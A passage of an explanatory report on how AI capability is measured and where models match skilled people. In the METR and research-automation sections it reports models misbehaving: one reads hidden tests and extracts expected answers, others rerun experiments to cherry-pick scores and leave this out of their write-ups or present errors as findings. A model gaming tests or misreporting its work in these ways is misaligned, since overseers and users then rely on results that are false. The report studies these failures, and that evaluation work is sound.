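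METR then finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes.

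The models come next. METR gives each model the tools it needs to work as an agent and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. A hypothetical model with h = 8 hours and k = 0.86 would complete about 86 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

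METR's 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80 per cent. For the invented model that is about 1.6 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because two numbers fix the whole curve. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the fitted curve.

Finally, METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

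### What a long horizon does not mean

An eight-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, partly because it writes code quickly and needs to look up fewer things.

The even chance of success at a model's time horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unless an employer knows in advance which tasks GPT-5 always gets right, somebody has to check all of its work.

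METR also based its task times on professionals who had not seen the tasks or the surrounding code before. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might need far less time.

In January 2026, one of the researchers who devised the measure listed further misreadings in a note for METR (2026). Doubling a model's horizon does not double the share of work it can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate even a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

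These limits matter because the chart is famous well beyond AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique by Nathan Witkin, describes engineers and business people sharing it online as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference and says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work. Most jobs involve other people and have goals that no computer can score.

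METR saw the effect of that tidiness when it gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not have used without changes, because it had poor test coverage, bad formatting or low general quality. The sample was small and those agents are long out of date, so their failure rate can't be applied to current models. The reason they failed still matters, because automatic scoring checks whether code works, but the people who maintain a program also have to read and extend it.

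How long a task takes may not always be a good measure of its difficulty. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance programming jobs and found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of success, although expensive jobs ought to take longer. The METR researcher wrote that the reason was still unknown.

### How precise the numbers are

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12 hours literally. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

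Changing the tasks can also change the results, even for the same models. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation, allowing for such errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because overstating every human time by a factor of two, for example, would double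 every model's horizon without changing the growth from one model to the next. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend.

METR's method also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 models and found that it fails for tasks of between two and 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the growth up to 2024 look more impressive than it was. It affects later growth much less, because the best models had horizons of about an hour by early 2025 and METR's assumption holds fairly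 well for longer tasks.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results on new tasks, many far longer than the old ones and some hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days for a skilled person. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

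They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half of METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The two horizons imply a similar rate, since going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. In January, Cotra's central guess was 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her original guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it doesn't show which of her judgements was better.

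On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. This is the most direct support for the claim that AI has reached human level in some fields, because the models and the professionals did the same work. Astra's scores on OSWorld and AutomationBench had no such comparison.

Optimisation means making something run faster or cost less. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on an optimisation task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent can make a change, time the result, and keep the change if it helps. Strong results on the same task were a main reason METR (2026) judged a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could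 fully automate AI research.

The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

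Even here the models are improving. METR rated test designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas designs from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably pass that bar and still not be one a researcher would choose. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to score them and can disagree. Neither task is ordinary programming, but software engineers make similar judgements when they decide what to test or whether a design is sound.

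An agent can pass the check on a checkable task without doing the work. In June METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task the model put code into its draft submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated these runs. A program that passes its tests only because the agent read them beforehand is no use to a customer, so engineers can't always rely on test results alone.

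### Two large rewrites

METR's tasks are small next to some of the work that engineers gave to agents in 2026. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude ported it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising throughout. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer can't have read every line. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and benefits from the story.

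*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes a larger rewrite at the code-hosting company GitHub. In about three and a half months, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Nobody did the rewrite without AI for comparison, so the saving is an informed guess, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for there to be no saving.

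These are complete projects on commercial software, so they are better evidence of agents' ability to sustain a long piece of work than any benchmark. But they also suit agents unusually well. In a rewrite, the old program already shows what the new one has to do, in more detail than any written specification, and engineers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. A team building a new product has to decide what the product should do, and may not find out for months whether it decided well.

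### What happens when OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how coding agents perform on real tasks from the company's researchers, rather than on tasks designed as tests. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent in March.

OpenAI's agents managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model to answer users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The second figure counts against the claim that AI has reached human level in software, because inference code is programming and OpenAI's agents are among the best. But it is a specialised kind of programming, and there is no human figure to compare it with. A good engineer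 from another company might also fail at most of these tasks without help.

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes how the company measures success. An AI classifier judged from the agents' work whether they had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

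In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a success rate of only 46 per cent on tasks of a few hours, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition sets no success rate. An agent that often fails can still be worth using if a researcher can spot the failure quickly and the attempt required little besides computing time.

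The 46 per cent depends partly on which tasks researchers delegate. They probably keep back some work that they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises the rate, but they also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers it. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level work as 2026 went on, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent may understate how much the agents improved.

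### Naam's case against the benchmark

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that data of this kind discredits the famous chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters estimate from benchmarks with horizons from real work at OpenAI and Google. Google's figures come from the model card, the technical description it published with Gemini 4 Argon.

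For the benchmark side, Naam uses estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR-style horizon. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matched models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the 26.7-hour estimate for the most capable models on 1 September instead raises the ratios to 133 and 177. These higher ratios imply that agents reached 80 per cent success on real work only for tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

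According to Naam, critics have replied that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The reply about ECI is fairly strong. The 26.7-hour estimate is for 80 per cent success, whereas METR measured its similar figure of 27 hours at 50 per cent. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the invented example, METR's result corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. The estimate that Naam criticises would then be about five times too long, judged by METR's later measurement of public models. But five and a half hours is still about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a better benchmark figure reduces the gap without closing it.

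Comparing the best model in the world with work done by OpenAI's and Google's agents is unfair if Anthropic is far ahead. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they compare matched models. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, without which no one outside the company can tell whether its agents do better on real work.

Impossible tasks could badly distort the 80% horizon. A task that researchers delegate may be impossible because the idea was wrong or the necessary data don't exist. Nobody has published the share of such tasks, but if it were 15 per cent, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the possible tasks to reach 80 per cent overall. On the curve from the invented example, this would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its former length but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. If more than 20 per cent of the tasks were impossible,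 even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

The two kinds of measurement also differ in almost every other respect:

| | METR's checkable tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written or selected for testing | Researchers' own work |
| Human time | Timed attempts or estimates | Estimates |
| Judge of success | Automatic scoring | AI classifier |
| Knowledge of earlier work needed | Little | Often a lot |
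| Result in November 2026 | 50 per cent success at up to 27 hours | 46 per cent success at two to four hours |

The last row shows the gap more fairly than Naam's ratios, because it needs no conversion from ECI and impossible tasks distort it less. It suggests that, at about the same success rate, the best public models handle tasks roughly ten times longer on METR's benchmark than OpenAI's agents do in its researchers' daily work. Some of that difference may come from the models rather than the tasks.

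Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an employer can hand over three days of ordinary work. His figures are weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving, and they don't point to a plateau. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in about eight months, which is fast progress even if METR's chart rises faster.

### The task, the project and the job

Programmers do much more than write code. They also work out what a client wants, decide which bugs to fix first, review colleagues' work, and take responsibility when a system fails. None of the tasks in METR's January collection requires talking to another person, and they require little knowledge of what a team has already tried.

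Using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its researchers' work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, the use of agents grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

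Agents are still taking over some of the work around the code. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI links to the agents' skill at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other system improvements. Helping a colleague find a fault is part of an engineer's job, and it takes more than the ability to write a program from instructions.

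On single tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result, the best models usually match or beat skilled programmers and finish sooner. The claim that AI has reached human level in software holds for these tasks. In this sense, Amodei's remark that Claude programs about as well as many of Anthropic's engineers is believable.

Whether the claim holds for a whole project depends on the project. The Bun and GitHub examples show that one engineer with agents can now do work that used to take a team, at least when an existing program defines the goal. Even then, an engineer supervised the agents, so the examples show what a person and agents can do together.

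AI does not yet match humans across the whole job of a software engineer. No published measurement shows an AI doing everything a software engineer does over several months, and without human help, OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher a morning. A human engineer with that record would need close supervision, and OpenAI's researchers supervise their agents in much the same way.

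## Other fields, and why AI is so uneven between them

AI does best on the parts of a programmer's job that a computer can test. In other fields, we can also ask whether AI matches skilled people on the whole job, only on a part that someone can check, or on neither. In mathematics, an unusually large part of the work can be checked, because a computer can verify a finished proof line by line.

### Mathematics

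On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

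Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. That is a much smaller job than reading 17 million lines.

Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He is a Harvard mathematician, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so the proof doesn't show what someone without his training could do with Claude. A person working without AI may also have proved the hypothesis. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other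 mathematicians months earlier, and that they were still working through it in late November.

Explaining the proof has been harder than checking it. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it also passed the checks. It is still far too long for a lecture. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear their colleague Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes.

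Mathematicians care about the explanation because they value a proof partly for its ideas. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March that he and his colleagues value problems like this one because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. When Williams wrote, nobody could say whether the proof contained either.

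A result from July was much easier to take in. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials (formulas such as x² + y). The conjecture held that if such a map stretches volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Claude found a map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map can undo. The problem had been open since 1939, but mathematicians verified the answer by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely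 to find it.

Experts have been poor at predicting how far this would go. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week before. TechSpot reports that the number theorist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from Claude's approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about the approaches, but the hypothesis was settled three months later.

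The August episode also bears on whether AI can choose its own problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told TechSpot that it was evidence of AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Claude found a worthwhile side question by itself, but it was working on a problem that a person had given it.

In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". The best systems are therefore better at proving theorems than nearly every mathematician alive. The 2026 results are much weaker evidence about the rest of a mathematician's work, which includes deciding which questions deserve years of effort and making the answers understandable to students and colleagues.

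### Medical diagnosis

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of the patient and has to ask questions and order tests. A separate AI model has the full record and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

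MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of these cases. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

MAI-DxO is one general model playing five doctors. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes their roles. "Dr Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely illnesses, and "Dr Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round. "Dr Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch the costs and review the work. In one case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5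 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They worked alone, whereas a hospital doctor with a baffling patient calls in specialists, and EconoTimes notes that the study included no specialist teams. The physicians' score of 47 per cent on ordinary emergency cases is so low that the format probably held them back. Doctors normally see the patient, but here they only answered written questions. The exercise also ended with a diagnosis, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have recovered faster.

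An earlier study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, was closer to practice because it used the records of real emergency patients. Researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three moments between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often beat the doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's advice couldn't affect their care. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, but it hasn't given a start date.

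AI is now better than a generalist working alone at diagnosing an illness from written information. This is an important part of medicine, and the AI's answer can be checked against a known diagnosis. Nobody has yet tested AI in this way on examining patients, persuading them to accept a treatment, or noticing a week later that the treatment isn't working.

### Forecasting

Forecasters estimate how likely events are, such as a government falling by June, and get a score once the outcome is known. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before.

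Metaculus also directly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

Skilled people and AI are therefore about equally good at answering forecasting questions. An analyst at a bank or a ministry also has to work out which questions matter and explain the answers to the people who must act on them. In the contest, people had already written the questions and set a clear rule for settling each one.

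Human forecasters have struggled to predict AI itself. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten.

### AI research

AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work, so the two can be compared within one field. The company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

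Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the gain from the paper's technique, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The full report of the same title (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, which is effectively nothing.

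Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, so random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A manager who relied on these reports would have adopted a useless method, so someone would have to check every result by hand.

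Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data, so the test was whether they could carry out the method rather than invent it. Both still fell short of the original, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without naming it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments.

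In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on whole projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two research teams' papers, which were finished but not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

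The agent did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas closely resembled those of the human teams, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It also stopped after spending less than half of its budget for model use.

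Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models might do better. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes an agent that also picked its own topics and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers placed them around the standard of a workshop, below that of a main conference, and rated them low for novelty. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

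### How a score turns into skill

Reinforcement learning explains much of this pattern, because it needs a score for every attempt. One round of training on code might go like this, with invented numbers:

1. The developer gives the model a task, such as writing a function that finds clashing appointments in a calendar, and holds back 20 tests that a correct function will pass.
2. The model writes 16 versions. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
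3. A computer runs all 16 versions against the tests, which takes a few seconds. Four pass every test and score 1, and the other 12 score 0.
4. The training software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each version's own score. This leaves 0.75 for each passing version and −0.25 for each failing one.
5. The software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The choices in the passing versions become slightly likelier, and those in the failing versions slightly less likely.

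In symbols, a basic form of the adjustment is:

Δθ = η × (1/16) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step, rᵢ for the score of version i, and r̄ for the average score. π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes version yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make that version more likely. If all 16 versions pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the adjustment is zero. The model learns only from tasks it sometimes gets right, so developers need huge numbers of tasks near the limit of its ability. They can get enough coding tasks because nobody has to read the answers.

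For a new bakery's business plan, the loop fails at step 3. The model can write 16 plans as easily as 16 functions, but properly testing them would mean opening 16 bakeries and waiting a couple of years. Even then, luck would affect the results far more than the plans would. If a better plan raised a bakery's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 390 bakeries on each plan to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

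The developer could ask experienced investors to grade the plans instead, but they would be slow and expensive, and they would disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the AI conference NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on grades this inconsistent would learn partly from noise.

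Another AI model could grade thousands of plans cheaply, but training would then reward whatever persuades the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to cheat in METR's tests even when a computer scored the result by running code. A grader that judges how convincing a plan sounds is probably easier to exploit.

A computer can check some parts of the plan, such as whether the cash-flow figures add up and whether the loan repayments match the interest rate. Training could make a model excellent at those parts without improving its judgement of whether the street needs another bakery.

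| Kind of work | What settles whether the answer is right | Wait for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Seconds or minutes |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Minutes to about a day |
| Diagnosis from old records | The illness already on file | None |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Weeks or months, but none for past questions |
| A new AI training method | A long and noisy training run | Hours or days |
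| A research paper | Experts, who often disagree | Months |
| A business plan | The fate of the business | Years |

The table also suggests why Epoch AI's test was so hard despite its numerical score. A check helps most when it is inexpensive and reliable. Each attempt at this test needed an expensive training run, so the models could try far fewer ideas than a programmer with a test suite. Chance also affected the results, so the models were less sure which ideas had worked.

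Besides being checkable, code and mathematics both consist entirely of text, and the internet holds enormous amounts of worked examples. AI companies also employ many programmers, who notice when a model is bad at programming and want to fix it. The training explanation fits the pattern across fields well, but these other factors may also explain part of it.

### Memory, learning and sight

A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so nothing it does for a customer makes it better at the next task. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that this is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on the test, which Khoja helped devise. Khoja and Hiscott consider long transcripts of earlier work an impractical substitute for such learning over weeks or months.

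They expected ordinary engineering to fix nearly everything else that GPT-5 lacked. They thought lasting memory would need a breakthrough, but only one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a public model would score above 95 on the ten abilities by the end of 2028.

Poor memory also causes problems within a single long project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had six AI agents attempt four research papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring cause was that the agents lost memory and context over long tasks. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested followed its instructions less closely as the days passed. It ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, and both of its papers exceeded a strict page limit.

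There are signs of progress on learning from experience. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it well from training, and long enough to need both strategy and tactics. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, Neon and Carbon, got much better at it over ten games, which no earlier model had done. Ten games give far less experience than a year in a job, but the result weakens any claim that models can't learn from practice at all. Learning on the job matters more than one more skill would because, as Epoch AI points out, a system that could do it might start out bad at some kind of work and become good at it without further training by its developer.

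Weak visual reasoning was another common explanation for uneven results in 2025. On one test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent, while people averaged 88.9. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. The models could apparently reason about the puzzles but had trouble interpreting the pictures. The gap may since have closed. These scores are more than a year old, and GPT-4o had scored only 43.8 per cent on the same spatial test 15 months before GPT-5.

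Models' slowness is a problem in settings that keep changing while they think. In *Brood War Bench*, by the developer Ben Swerdlow, models played 171 matches of StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which both sides move continuously. Older models played as if the game had turns, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still thinking. Newer models did this less, but none played above the level of a beginner. Astra won most often. The same model family had used fewer moves than the median person in the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3.

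### Whether skill carries over

If practice on proofs and code also makes models better at open-ended work, the domain claim should come to hold in new fields with little extra training. Otherwise, developers will have to train models for each field separately. Williams raises this second possibility after the Riemann proof, suggesting that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

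Some skill clearly transfers between fields. MAI-DxO runs on a general model, and the same kind of model writes code. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on METR's judgement tasks, which are hard to score. But two skills can improve together without one causing the other. Companies seldom publish what their training contains, and they may be paying experts to grade this sort of open-ended work.

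Epoch AI's staff tested transfer more directly. They gave AI models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read.

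Astra's pilot experiment failed in a more revealing way. Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Spotting the error required only a suspicion that the set-up was wrong, not advanced mathematics. The agents in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Owen and Bye also missed or ignored signs that something was wrong with their own results.

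Newer models haven't removed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) retested six models, including the two with the highest combined benchmark scores, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee. The two kinds of ability are more closely linked in people. A mathematician who could prove the Riemann hypothesis might plan a poor first experiment, but would probably plan a decent one within weeks.

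So skill seems to carry over between fields, but much less than in a person, and too little for success in mathematics to predict success in management or teaching. This makes Masad's plan to automate one sector after another more realistic than waiting for a single model to become good at everything. It also means the plan will take a lot of work. Programmers already had tests and mathematicians had Lean, whereas Epoch's staff had to write their own marking scheme and found that marking took more work than it does for most benchmarks. They have since handed the basic charts in one task over to Fable 5.1, because it usually gets them right first time. In fields where experts can't agree on a marking scheme, progress may depend on models that learn on the job.

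## How forecasts of steadily rising ability are made

Forecasters who expect AI to reach human level in one field after another usually extend a measured trend. In the simpler version, ability grows by a constant percentage each month. In the other version, the growth rate rises because AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI.

### Extending the trend

The plain version needs only one formula:

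horizon after t months = H × 2^(t/d)

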